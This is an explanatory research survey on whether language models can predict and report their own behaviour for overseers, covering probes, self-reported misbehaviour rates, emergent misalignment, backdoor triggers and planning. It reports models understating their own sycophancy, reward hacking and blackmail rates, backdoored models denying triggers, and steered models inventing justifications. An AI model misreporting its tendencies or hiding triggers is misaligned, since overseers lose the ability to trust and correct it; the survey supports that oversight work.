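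On these, a model's own activations gave better predictions for facts but not for mathematics. Each probe's score was the chance that it would rank a correctly answered question above an incorrectly answered one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The factual advantage is usually given as about 5%, meaning that the model's own probe closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. In one analysis of the model Gemma on trivia questions, its own probe improved the score by 0.034, or 6.8% of that gap. This implies that the outside probe scored about 0.50, so Gemma's own probe did only slightly better than chance.

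Selecting questions this way also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Any sign in the second model's activations that the second model will answer correctly now points to the wrong prediction about the target, because the target must have got the question wrong. An overseer could not select questions this way in advance, since doing so depends on knowing how both models answered.

Whether a model knows an obscure fact depends on what it retained from training, whereas the difficulty of a mathematical problem may depend more on the problem itself, which any model can read. This could explain why the results for facts and mathematics differed. For facts, the advantage grew in the later layers of the network, which fits a process of retrieving memories. The factual result gives some support to premise 1, that the AI has information outsiders lack, but only relative to outsiders without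 access to its activations. It does not support premise 2, because the researchers extracted the information with a probe and did not ask the model to use it.

### Why the results differ

The table gives results for models trained on the same behaviour of the same target. Scores in different rows measure different things, so they can be compared only within a row.

| What the models had to predict | Target's accuracy | Other model's accuracy |
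|---|---|---|
| A property of Llama 70B's short answer | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| A property of GPT-4o's short answer | 49.4% | 36.6% |
| The effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| The effect of activation patching on Qwen3-8B | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Whether Llama 70B gives way to pushback | 74.5% | 76.5% |

The advantages are clearest when the target has been trained to predict itself and the behaviour is a word or a letter. They disappear for the varied conversations in *Would this change your answer?*. For film reviews and stories, the models could not beat the baseline. This pattern is roughly what self-simulation predicts. Responses to pushback fit that explanation less well. A model would have to simulate both its first answer and its reply to the user's doubt, but the outsider's success suggests that an outsider can also predict much of this behaviour from the kind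 of question alone.

The choice of outsider matters as much as the task. Introspect-Bench used untrained models from different developers, which are easy to beat. The language study included models that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training, and it found no advantage. No row in the table involves an outsider that similar. Repeating the hint experiment with a sister model of Qwen as the outsider, trained on the same examples, would show how much of Qwen's 25-point lead is due to similarity.

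### From answers to choices

Most of these experiments test answers that have little to do with what a model wants or values. Predicting the second letter of an animal's name and probing for factual recall show what kinds of access are possible, but an overseer is more likely to ask whether an agent will rewrite a test. The price question and similar prompts from Binder and colleagues are closer to that question, because the model picks between two courses of action. The self-prediction advantage in their experiment held across most properties and sets of prompts, though each choice was a single letter with nothing at stake.

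A model's advantage over an outside predictor might be larger for choices than for factual questions. An outsider can often predict a factual answer by working out what is true. When there is no right answer, the outsider has to know the model's preferences, which may be as particular to that model as its memory for trivia. But whether a model gives way to pushback also depends more on disposition than on fact, and the outsider predicted that just as well as the model did.

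The more serious limitation is that an overseer who can run the prompt has little use for a forecast that is right 48.5% of the time. A good forecast would be more useful for a choice that follows long reasoning, because running the model then takes more compute. But to predict its choice before it starts reasoning, the coding agent would have to simulate pages of text it has not yet written. Once it has written them, it has only a short step left to simulate, so self-simulation may work, but an overseer with the model and the same text can run that step too.

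## Describing one's own tendencies across many situations

Before deploying a model, overseers want to know how often it will lie, cheat or give in to pressure. These are tendencies, so a single answer reveals little about them. Self-simulation also helps less here than with single prompts, because a model would have to simulate and count hundreds of answers to estimate a rate.

Blandfort and Pawar compared each model's predictions of its own rates with several alternative forecasts to test whether models know these rates in some other way. Each model's description of itself fit other AI assistants about as well as it fit that model.

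### The nine evaluations

| Evaluation | Behaviour | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| DiscrimEval | Treating applicants differently by age, sex or race in decisions such as loans and parole | Types of decision and applicant |
| PropensityBench | Using a forbidden tool under growing pressure | Task scenarios |
| Capability | Answering exam questions correctly | Academic subjects |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a correct answer when a user objects | Academic subjects |
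| Reward hacking | Picking an answer it believes wrong because it earns more points | Academic subjects |
| τ² policy | Making a booking change that an airline's rules forbid | Tasks and types of rule |
| τ² transfer | Handing a customer over to a human | Tasks and types of rule |
| MASK | Asserting something it disbelieves | Topics and styles of prompt |
| Agentic misalignment | Blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die | Combinations of goal and threat |

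The study's twelve entries cover nine models. Six are small or medium-sized and appear once each. The other three, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, appear twice each, once with a little written reasoning and once without.

The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions of an evaluation. Suppose a model abandons 10% of its correct answers in mathematics, 30% in history and 50% in law. If it predicts 20%, 40% and 60%, it gets a perfect correlation of 1 even though every prediction is too high, because the predictions rise in step with the measured rates. If it predicts 0% for every subject, it scores zero.

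The measured rates are uncertain too. With 20 questions per subject, a model whose true rate is 30% will often have a measured rate of 20% or 40%, so even a forecaster who knew the true rates would not score 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimated this forecaster's score, called the noise ceiling, for each of the 108 combinations of entry and evaluation. They dropped six combinations with a ceiling below about 0.71 and nine in which the model never showed the behaviour.

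The researchers also tried to avoid picking only the questions that happened to work. For eight of the evaluations, they tuned their methods on one part of the data, wrote down what they expected to find, and then scored the rest once. Nine of their thirteen predictions held, one held partly and three failed. They did no tuning on agentic misalignment.

### Self-report and its controls

In the simplest version of the test, a model read a description of a situation and said how many times out of 100 it would act in a given way. These self-reports had an average correlation of 0.04 with behaviour, making them almost useless as predictions. The models did better when given more information, but so did the alternatives.

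| Information given | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | An alternative that does not ask the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured record on other conditions | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (an outside analyst) |
| The exact test items | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

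The generic question in the middle column is the simplest control. The same model sees the same items but predicts what capable AI agents in general would do. A model with access to its own tendencies should predict its behaviour better when asked about itself. Instead, with the exact items, it did 0.03 worse when asked about itself than when asked the generic question (95% confidence interval from 0.10 worse to 0.03 better).

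One objection is that the description still addressed the model as "you", so the model might have simulated itself even when answering about others. Blandfort and Pawar therefore rewrote the text around the items in the third person. On the tuning data, questions about the model itself and questions about AI agents in general then scored within 0.01 of each other.

The 0.35 for other models' answers is weaker evidence against privileged access than it looks. It comes from averaging many forecasts, which cancels some of their individual errors and gives the average an advantage over any one model. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behaviour. Scored this way, the answers had a correlation of 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and 0.25 with the behaviour of the others.

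The outside analyst was Claude Sonnet 4, which may be better at reading records than some of the models it was predicting. To check this, Blandfort and Pawar gave six models their own records and one another's. The models predicted their own behaviour from their own records with a correlation of 0.24, and other models' behaviour from those models' records with one of 0.25. The useful information was in the record, and it was no more useful to the model that had produced it than to the other models.

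The best forecast of a model's behaviour was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which had a correlation of 0.53 with it and required no questions. Comparing this forecast with self-report isn't fair, because it requires running other models on the same conditions, but it helps to show how much there was for a model to know about itself beyond what it shared with the others. If the average has a correlation of *r* with a model's behaviour and the noise ceiling is *c*, then 1 − (*r*/*c*)² estimates the share of the variation that is peculiar to that model. With *r* at 0.6 and *c* at 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. The share was about 0.04 for Capability, because the same subjects are hard for different models, so a failure to show self-knowledge there means little. For forbidden changes to airline bookings, it was about 0.97.

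When models saw the exact items, their self-predictions did correlate weakly (0.12) with the part of their behaviour that the average of other models did not explain, mainly in demographic bias and sycophancy. Some of this correlation could come from general insight into the items that was not reflected in the other models' behaviour. The self-predictions were also of little use to an overseer. On the tuning data, the average of other models scored 0.61 alone and 0.56 in a learned combination with the self-predictions.

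A further test on the tuning data found weak evidence of self-simulation. When models saw exam questions and predicted a named model's accuracy, their predictions matched their own accuracy (0.28) better than the named model's (0.21). Reading the questions seems to have triggered the process the models would use to answer them, regardless of which model they were predicting. However, the self-prediction advantage first seen on this evaluation almost disappeared on the test data.

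### A bias in the model's favour

Models answered differently when asked about themselves rather than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates for themselves that were 0.15 lower on average. A model that expected other agents to misbehave in 35 cases out of 100 would typically predict about 20 for itself. The difference shrank to 0.09 when models could see the exact items. On Capability, where a high rate is flattering, models predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

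The generic question removes most of the understatement, but its answers are no closer to the true rates. Across all nine evaluations, self-reports were too low by 0.19 on average and generic reports by 0.07, but the typical error, ignoring direction, was 0.25 for self-reports and 0.27 for generic reports. For reward hacking, self-reports were 0.02 too low, while generic reports were 0.31 too high.

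The bias may arise partly because models answer questions about themselves differently from questions about other agents. When Blandfort and Pawar changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of those about AI agents in general. A model's answers about itself tended to be policies, such as "I would not", while its answers about others were estimates of frequency. Similarly, Moran argues that people answer "What will I do?" by considering what to do. A policy given in answer to that question may be sincere but still predict behavior poorly.

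Models denied bad behaviour more strongly when the description spelled it out. One small Gemini model predicted it would reward-hack 75% of the time when the behaviour was described vaguely, and 0% of the time when the description made clear that it meant picking a wrong answer for points.

The models might know how often they do something and be hiding it. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique that lets people admit to something without saying so directly. The model sees a list of behaviours and reports only how many of them it would do. They then estimate the rate of a sensitive behaviour by comparing this count with the count for the same list without it. Across four evaluations, these estimates had zero correlation with what the models did. This makes concealment less likely, but Blandfort and Pawar accept that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

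People have a similar bias. They typically believe that they are more likely than their peers to be selfless, kind and generous. Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, call this belief logically and statistically suspect. People can't, on average, be more generous than their peers. But this pattern alone doesn't show which belief is wrong. As the paper notes, people might be too cynical about others or too charitable about themselves.

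Researchers can test how well people predict their own and their peers' behaviour by comparing the forecasts with what people do. Suppose 80% of a group say they will give to charity, and they expect 50% of their peers to give. If 40% give, they overestimated their own giving by 40 percentage points and their peers' by 10. An article in *The Psychologist* reports that people forecast their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own, even though they have much better access to their own thoughts than to anyone else's.

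The comparison with language models is only partial. A forecast about peers concerns a group, which is usually easier to predict than an individual. Blandfort and Pawar scored the generic answers against the behaviour of one model, so those answers lacked that advantage and still did at least as well as the self-reports. The causes may also differ, since people may want to think well of themselves, while training may have made "I would not" a model's usual reply to questions about misconduct.

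### Larger models and the limits of the test

The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allow a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher. The confidence interval, −0.12 to 0.17, is too wide to rule out a real improvement. Across the twelve entries, more capable models tended to give better self-reports, but a trend of that size would arise by chance about 12% of the time. When shown the exact items, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller ones 0.32. Asking the question without reference to the self did not lower the frontier models' scores.

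Each correlation rests on between 7 and 33 conditions, so results for a single model on a single evaluation are unreliable. Several frontier models never misbehaved on some of the agentic evaluations, and the study can't determine whether they were safe or had recognised the tests. On these evaluations, the models also made their forecasts from only the opening of a long interaction.

The main score is also narrower than the question an overseer would ask. It rewards a model for knowing that it yields more on law than on mathematics, but not for knowing that it yields more than other models do. The evidence on whether models know how much they yield overall is discouraging too. Their self-reports were too low by almost the same amount as other models' self-reports, so each model seems to have given a figure that any of them would have given.

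### Training a model on its own record

Training might give models the self-knowledge they lack. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often four models answered "yes" to different families of questions, then finetuned each model to state its own rates. They tested the models on new categories of question. The test used how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means saying "yes" than when it means saying "no", which differs a lot between models.

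All four models became much better at predicting this gap. For Llama-3.3-70B, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the behaviour that the models were learning to predict. If a model that says "yes" 40% of the time learns to report 40%, and the training raises its actual rate to 55%, its report describes the model before training. The developer can measure the new rate and train again, but that may change the rate again. The process ends only when a round of training leaves the rate unchanged. Gemma, whose gap moved by 0.05 on average, nearly reached that point in one round. Llama's gap moved by 0.27, and Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained model is partly describing its behaviour before training.

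Finetuning can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After finetuning, Gemma's self-reports on demographic bias improved by 0.41, but other models' average prediction of Gemma also improved by 0.12 because its behaviour had become more typical. Subtracting that improvement leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be self-knowledge. All four models made some such gain on demographic bias, but not consistently on sycophancy or capability.

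Training a model to predict its answers to single prompts did not help it describe its general tendencies. Blandfort and Pawar repeated the kind of training that Binder and colleagues had used, and Llama's accuracy in predicting its own answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reported and actual rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis based on where the information is. When a model processes a prompt, its activations contain much of what will determine its answer, so finetuning only has to connect that information to a report. A rate across hundreds of situations results from the weights acting on many different inputs, so it is not in the activations of any single run. On this account, finetuning can only teach the model to associate a family of questions with a number, as it might learn the population of a city, which would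 explain why the gains didn't spread to other kinds of behaviour. Training a probe to predict a model's rates from its activations while it answers could test this by showing whether the information is missing or merely unreported.

### Habits that finetuning put there

Other experiments show that models can describe their own habits correctly without any training in self-description. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to always take the riskier of two options, such as a 50% chance of $100 over a certain $50. The training examples never mentioned a taste for risk, but when asked to describe themselves, the models used words like "bold" and "risk-taking". Owain Evans, the senior author, discusses the results with Daniel Filan in *Owain Evans on LLM Psychology*. He adds that models finetuned to write insecure code described themselves as sometimes writing code with vulnerabilities,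 and gave themselves low scores for alignment.

But some of these models also described other people the same way. When asked about a friend called Alice, a model trained to take risks tended to describe her as risk-taking too, although it had no information about her. It distinguished itself from Alice only if its training had included several characters with different habits. Without such examples, the model's statement that it takes risks may have meant little more than that people in general do.

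The models' reports were much less reliable for habits with a hidden trigger. Betley and colleagues trained some models to take risks only when the user opened with a greeting, then asked them whether their behaviour depended on an incidental feature of the prompt. On average, these models gave "yes" a higher probability than models for which the greeting made no difference. Evans says the difference was modest and results varied between training runs. The effect was reversed in models that wrote insecure code only after a trigger, which tended to deny having one. Threatening them with penalties for lying changed their answers, which suggests that they may have been lying at first. These reports would have been weak evidence of hidden triggers, which an overseer would particularly want to know about.

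In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made three sizes of GPT-4.1 harmful by finetuning them on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. Narrow training of this kind can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the change by finetuning the models again on correct answers or secure code.

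At each stage, the researchers gave the models 320 provocative prompts and scored the most harmful of ten responses to each on a scale from 0 to 1. They also asked the models to rate themselves in four ways, including an indirect one in which the model had to answer an unrelated question in one language if the model was harmless and in another if it was harmful. After the trivia training, the average harmfulness score rose from 0.07 to 0.71, and the average self-rating reached 0.62. Both fell after the second round of training. Across 15 versions of the models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness correlated at 0.79.

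This result is much stronger than anything in *Strangers to Themselves*, but the task was easier because the models had to register a large change in their general character rather than identify the situations where they misbehaved more. The result also needs the generic control, because a model that has become hostile and cynical might rate every AI system as harmful, just as the risk-trained models attributed their habit to Alice.

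### Stated preferences and later behaviour

Overseers might instead ask models what they prefer and use the answers to predict what they will do. This requires models to have consistent preferences, and many do. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes for each model and subject area predicted 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it. But as the title suggests, consistent choices between outcomes do not guarantee that a model will act on those preferences in other situations.

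Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested the connection at the UK AI Security Institute. They asked five frontier models to choose between every pair of 72 possible recipients of donations and ranked the recipients by the results. In separate conversations, they then gave the models tasks involving the same recipients:

- The models advised a user which of two recipients to support. The rankings implied by their advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 with their preferences.
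- The models sometimes refused to advise, and they did so more often when the recipients were ones they liked less. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.83.
- The models answered reading questions after being told that correct answers would earn money for a recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear effect. In one of the models that did better, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between its most and least preferred recipients.
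- The models worked on longer tasks with tools, again to earn money for a recipient. None of them performed measurably differently for recipients they preferred, although the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

The preferences predicted behaviour best when the two questions were nearly the same. Preferring a charity and recommending one probably draw on much the same associations. The request for advice also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Slama and colleagues think the results probably reflect associations learned in training, not the pursuit of goals. They also suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh a weak preference once a model has a task to do.

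Blandfort and Pawar also criticize work in this area for lacking a forecast made without consulting the model. If all five models like the same charities, one model's stated preferences could predict another's advice as well as the second model's own stated preferences do. The way researchers ask also affects the result. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied 24 models and argue that forcing a choice between two options mixes real preferences with effects of the question format.

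### Access or a learned self-description

The positive and negative results may be compatible. A model that has learned to take risks everywhere could have that tendency in its activations on every run, including the run in which it describes itself. A tendency to give way more often on law than on chemistry might appear only when someone compares many runs. If so, Blandfort and Pawar's explanation would apply to detailed profiles of behaviour but not to broad traits. Models would then be better at reporting "I take risks" than "I give way most often on law".

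Even then, the report might not be introspective. Finetuning could teach a model to behave like a certain kind of character and, at the same time, to describe itself as that character. Vaugrante and colleagues acknowledge that their results are consistent with this. Evans says "we don't really know" whether the risk-taking models' self-descriptions are introspective. He points out that another model could read the training examples and predict the same trait, so a developer who has those examples wouldn't need the self-description.

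The source of a model's self-description, whether its current behaviour or a learned character, matters most when the two differ. They differed in some of the models that Vaugrante and colleagues tried to repair. After the second round of trivia training, the average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14, while measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model had almost recovered, but the two smaller ones remained considerably more harmful than they were originally. An overseer who relied on the self-ratings would have stopped the repair too early.

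## Decisions encoded before the reasoning is written

Premise 1 of the first-person argument requires an AI to have information about its upcoming choice that outsiders lack. When overseers can read the model's reasoning, the premise holds only if the model's activations indicate the choice before the text does.

Researchers use two steps to test whether a model encodes a decision before it writes its reasoning. First, they record the activations at the same point in many runs and train a probe to predict from them what the model goes on to do. Then they change the activations and see whether the model behaves differently. A successful probe shows that the activations predict the choice, but only the intervention can show that they help cause it.

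### A rhyme chosen before the line

In the best-known example, Jack Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, the first line of a couplet, about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line ended with "like a starving rabbit". As Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, so the model had candidate rhymes before it began the second line. When the experimenters suppressed the "rabbit" representation, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

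The suppression makes the evidence for planning convincing. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, point out that a probe could predict the later outputs of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. They call something a plan only if it causes the model both to produce the later word (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). In Haiku, changing the planned rhyme also changed the words leading up to it.

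### How far ahead models plan

Hanna and Ameisen looked for both kinds of planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, a model had to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an" because the word after it should be "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. The largest model's activations represented "accountant" before it wrote the article. Switching off this representation made "an" less likely, and strengthening it in cases where the model had gone wrong made "an" much more likely.

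That plan extends only one word beyond the next. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the model's representation of one rhyme sound with another at the end of the first line. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. However, the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did, so the models did little to prepare for the rhyme they already represented. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14-billion-parameter model.

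Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, which answered with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They found no sign of a plan, because the representation of "habit" had no effect until the model reached that word. The same model did plan in some programming exercises. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item, which Python numbers as 1. The model wrote a comma several tokens before the "1", and was already representing the "1" at that point. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

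Larger models do not always use the plans that a probe can find in them. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest models of three families. Replacing the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme changed the rhyme 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, using the most effective replacement. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when they produced the rhyming word. An overseer could have used the probe to forecast the rhyme in all three models, but could have prevented it by changing the activations at the line break only in Gemma.

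A model can also represent options that it does not take. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured how much information a model's activations shared with possible continuations of a text. How far ahead the models planned depended on the task, and their activations contained information about correct continuations that the models never wrote. Finding an option in the activations is therefore weak evidence that the model will choose it.

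### Tool calls that a probe can read in advance

Overseers worry about decisions very different from choosing a rhyme. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a choice that agents make constantly: whether to call a tool (another program) or reply without one. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two sets of requests, When2Call and BFCL.

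The best probes trained on the activations just before the first token of reasoning scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score dropped soon after the reasoning began, then rose to nearly 1 by its end.

These scores make the decisions look more settled than they were. The early readings matched those taken at the end of the reasoning in just over 80% of cases, so the reasoning may have changed the outcome in many of the others. Some of the early signal may also have come from the request itself. If a user asks for a song and the only tool changes the volume, anyone who sees the request and the tool can guess that the model will decline.

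To test for causation, Esakkiraja and colleagues used steering, which means adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. They computed the direction by taking the average activations from cases where the model called a tool and subtracting the average from cases where it did not. Adding this direction should make a tool call more likely, and subtracting it should make one less likely. They report that steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the requests. The table gives the flip rates for the strongest steering, each based on 100 examples.

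| Model and requests | Tool calls prevented | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so not just any disturbance to the model produces the effect. The experiment shows that the direction being tested influences the decision. But the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning, so it is unclear how much of the influence comes from the state before the reasoning starts.

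The written reasoning often justified the flipped decision. When a user said "play baby Shark" and the only available tool was for setting the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play songs. Under steering, it reasoned that the user must want the volume tool and set the volume to 100. Two other language models compared the steered and unsteered responses. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B. In 53 of these, the reasoning relied on invented facts, settings or user wishes. In the other five, the reasoning mentioned an obstacle but dismissed it.

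Steering the model away from a tool call more often produced long hesitation. When asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, then asked the user for more information. Steering did not always change the decision. In one case, the model reasoned at much greater length than usual about the weather in Quintana Roo, then made the same tool call as before.

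### Reasoning that continues after the answer is settled

Overseers can look for an early decision without a probe by interrupting the model. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, 2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately, which showed what it would have answered at every stage. For Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. When the task was to choose a tool, the answer hardly ever changed.

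An overseer could use this to predict many of the model's final answers with only a few tokens. In 68% of queries, the answer the model gave without reasoning never changed, so running it once without reasoning would have predicted at least 68% of its final answers. The overseer could not tell from that run alone which answers would later change.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found that a model's answer can be predictable before it reasons and still be open to change. The study gave yes-or-no questions to five small models that had no special training in long reasoning. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes could predict their answers with scores above 0.9 on most tasks, and nearly perfect scores on questions about whether a historical statement contained an anachronism. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading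 version, every model changed more than half of its answers to the anachronism questions. The early state was therefore a good predictor of the answer only when the model wrote its own reasoning.

Logical deduction was the exception among the four tasks, with probes scoring only 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also helped most on this task, raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, for example, from 65.4% to 89.6%. If a model needs written reasoning to find the answer, a probe has less to detect before the reasoning begins.

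In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in much larger models. They compared a probe with a monitor, a second language model that read the reasoning so far and identified which answer it pointed to. On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer long before the monitor could. On graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor both began near chance and improved at almost the same rate.

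The recall result overstates how far behind an outsider would be. Boppana and colleagues let the monitor reply that the text did not yet indicate an answer, to discourage it from solving the question itself. An overseer who wanted a forecast could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer to an easy question by solving it.

### Decisions that form at the end

In some tasks, probes can barely detect the decision until the reasoning is almost finished. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a digit occurred an odd or even number of times in a sequence. While Qwen3-32B counted, a probe for the final answer stayed at about 0.5, which is chance. It jumped to 0.94 only after the model had counted the last digit. This is expected, because one more occurrence reverses the answer. On commonsense questions, the probe found a rough signal earlier, but it gave the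 correct answer less often than the model did when answering without reasoning.

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) examined a decision closer to a judgment than counting, which has a right answer that depends on every step. Qwen3-8B followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak up, for example to correct a mistake, or stay silent. Probes scored 0.66 at predicting the model's decision before it began to reason, little better than the 0.63 of a simple classifier given only the words of the conversation. The probes scored between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then 0.976 at its end.

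When Mendi and Bent trained the same model to decide without reasoning, a probe could read the decision from the prompt with a score of 0.997. Reasoning therefore seems to have postponed the decision, since neither the model nor the task required it to come late. In a separate test, they compared keeping only the first half of the reasoning with replacing all of it with meaningless filler. Keeping the first half brought the model's decisions closer to the ones it made after full reasoning, so what the model wrote modestly affected what it did.

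The evidence comes from only 196 short, reconstructed conversations, and in full-length conversations the probes detected a modest signal before the reasoning that the words alone did not explain. The probes also looked at one token at a time, which may partly explain the flat scores in the middle of the reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that single-token probes did little better than chance at reading answers partway through a chain of thought, whereas probes that combined information from many tokens succeeded. This limitation is less likely to explain the low score before the reasoning, because a single-token probe at the same point worked almost perfectly on the model that decided directly.

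The results of Esakkiraja et al. and of Mendi and Bent look contradictory because both studies tested small Qwen3 models deciding whether to act. The choices may differ in how much thought they need. It is often obvious from a request whether a suitable tool is available, but less obvious whether a conversation would benefit from an interruption. The results of Cox et al. and Boppana et al. fit this explanation, but nobody has tested it by giving one model both kinds of choice and using the same probes and controls. If it is right, early decisions are most common for the choices an outsider can most easily predict.

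### Probes that read the next word

A probe that seems to detect a model's decision about its final answer may instead be detecting the next answer the model will mention. Reasoning usually mentions several possible answers, and just before the model writes one of them, its activations must contain the information needed to write it.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (November 2026), Han, Kim and Jeon distinguished reading a model's final answer from reading the candidate it is about to name. They gave models puzzles with several candidate answers and found the points where the model was about to name a wrong candidate for the first time in its reasoning and had not yet named the right one. At those points, they trained one probe to read the next candidate and another, of the same design, to read the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time.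 The second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B.

The second probe found no signal for the final answer, though it could detect an artificial one that Han and colleagues added to the activations, even at a tenth of full strength. A natural signal could still exist in another form. In an exploratory test, they also swapped the activations before one candidate's name with those before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer almost never changed.

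The same study contains a counterexample. When Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, probes predicted its final answer much better than the next option it would mention, even before the reasoning had referred to any option. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe's prediction matched the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. This is some of the best evidence for premise 1, because an outsider who predicted the correct answer each time would have been wrong about all 102 choices. Han and colleagues can't say why the result reversed, since the model, the task, the probe and the places they examined all changed together.

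The confound affects some of the earlier findings more than others. Esakkiraja and colleagues took their first reading before the model had written anything, when the next token was the start of its reasoning rather than a tool call. Mendi and Bent's score of 0.976 was measured at the end of the reasoning, when the model is about to output its decision and has probably just written it down. At that point, an overseer might be able to learn the decision from the text without using a probe.

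### Who can use an early decision

An early decision gives the AI information that the text lacks, but the developer can read the activations that encode the decision. In the earlier coding example, the agent could predict its choice better than an overseer who always stated 0.80 if it could tell which of two states its deliberation had reached. A probe that distinguished the two states would remove that advantage. The overseer might even identify the state before the agent does, because the probe works whether or not the agent can report its state.

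If the decision forms late, neither the coding agent nor the overseer has this information when the agent has only begun to reason and could still reach either state. The best credence for both is then the overall repair rate of 0.80, which the overseer can estimate from replays. Asking the agent before the decision forms would not help, even if it answered honestly, but the overseer could still check the activations or the text at the end of the reasoning and block the action.

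Probes have limitations that could leave the AI with some advantage. They require past cases with known outcomes and access to the model's activations, which customers who rent a model don't have. They can also fail on unfamiliar material. Mendi and Bent's probes, trained on short reconstructed conversations, did little better than chance on complete ones. Even a developer needs a new probe for each kind of decision. An agent that could accurately report its own early decisions, without separate training for each kind, would save the developer that work and give customers information they couldn't get from a probe.

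## Reporting an intention from internal states

A model's statement about its plans can be true by luck. When the coding agent says it intends to repair the program, it may only be repeating what assistants usually say. In that case, it would have said the same thing even if its activations had encoded a decision to rewrite the test instead. A report is grounded if it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. Researchers test for grounding by changing a model's activations and checking whether its reports change to match.

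### Inserting a concept into the activations

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey, describes the best-known test. To find a pattern of activations that stands for "bread", for example, Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that a researcher could put "thoughts" into its network and would do so on some trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. He added the bread pattern to one layer while the model read the question and answered.

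To succeed, the model had to say yes, name the concept, and report the thought before mentioning the word. The order mattered because a model that had already written about bread might have inferred the thought from its own text, as any reader could.

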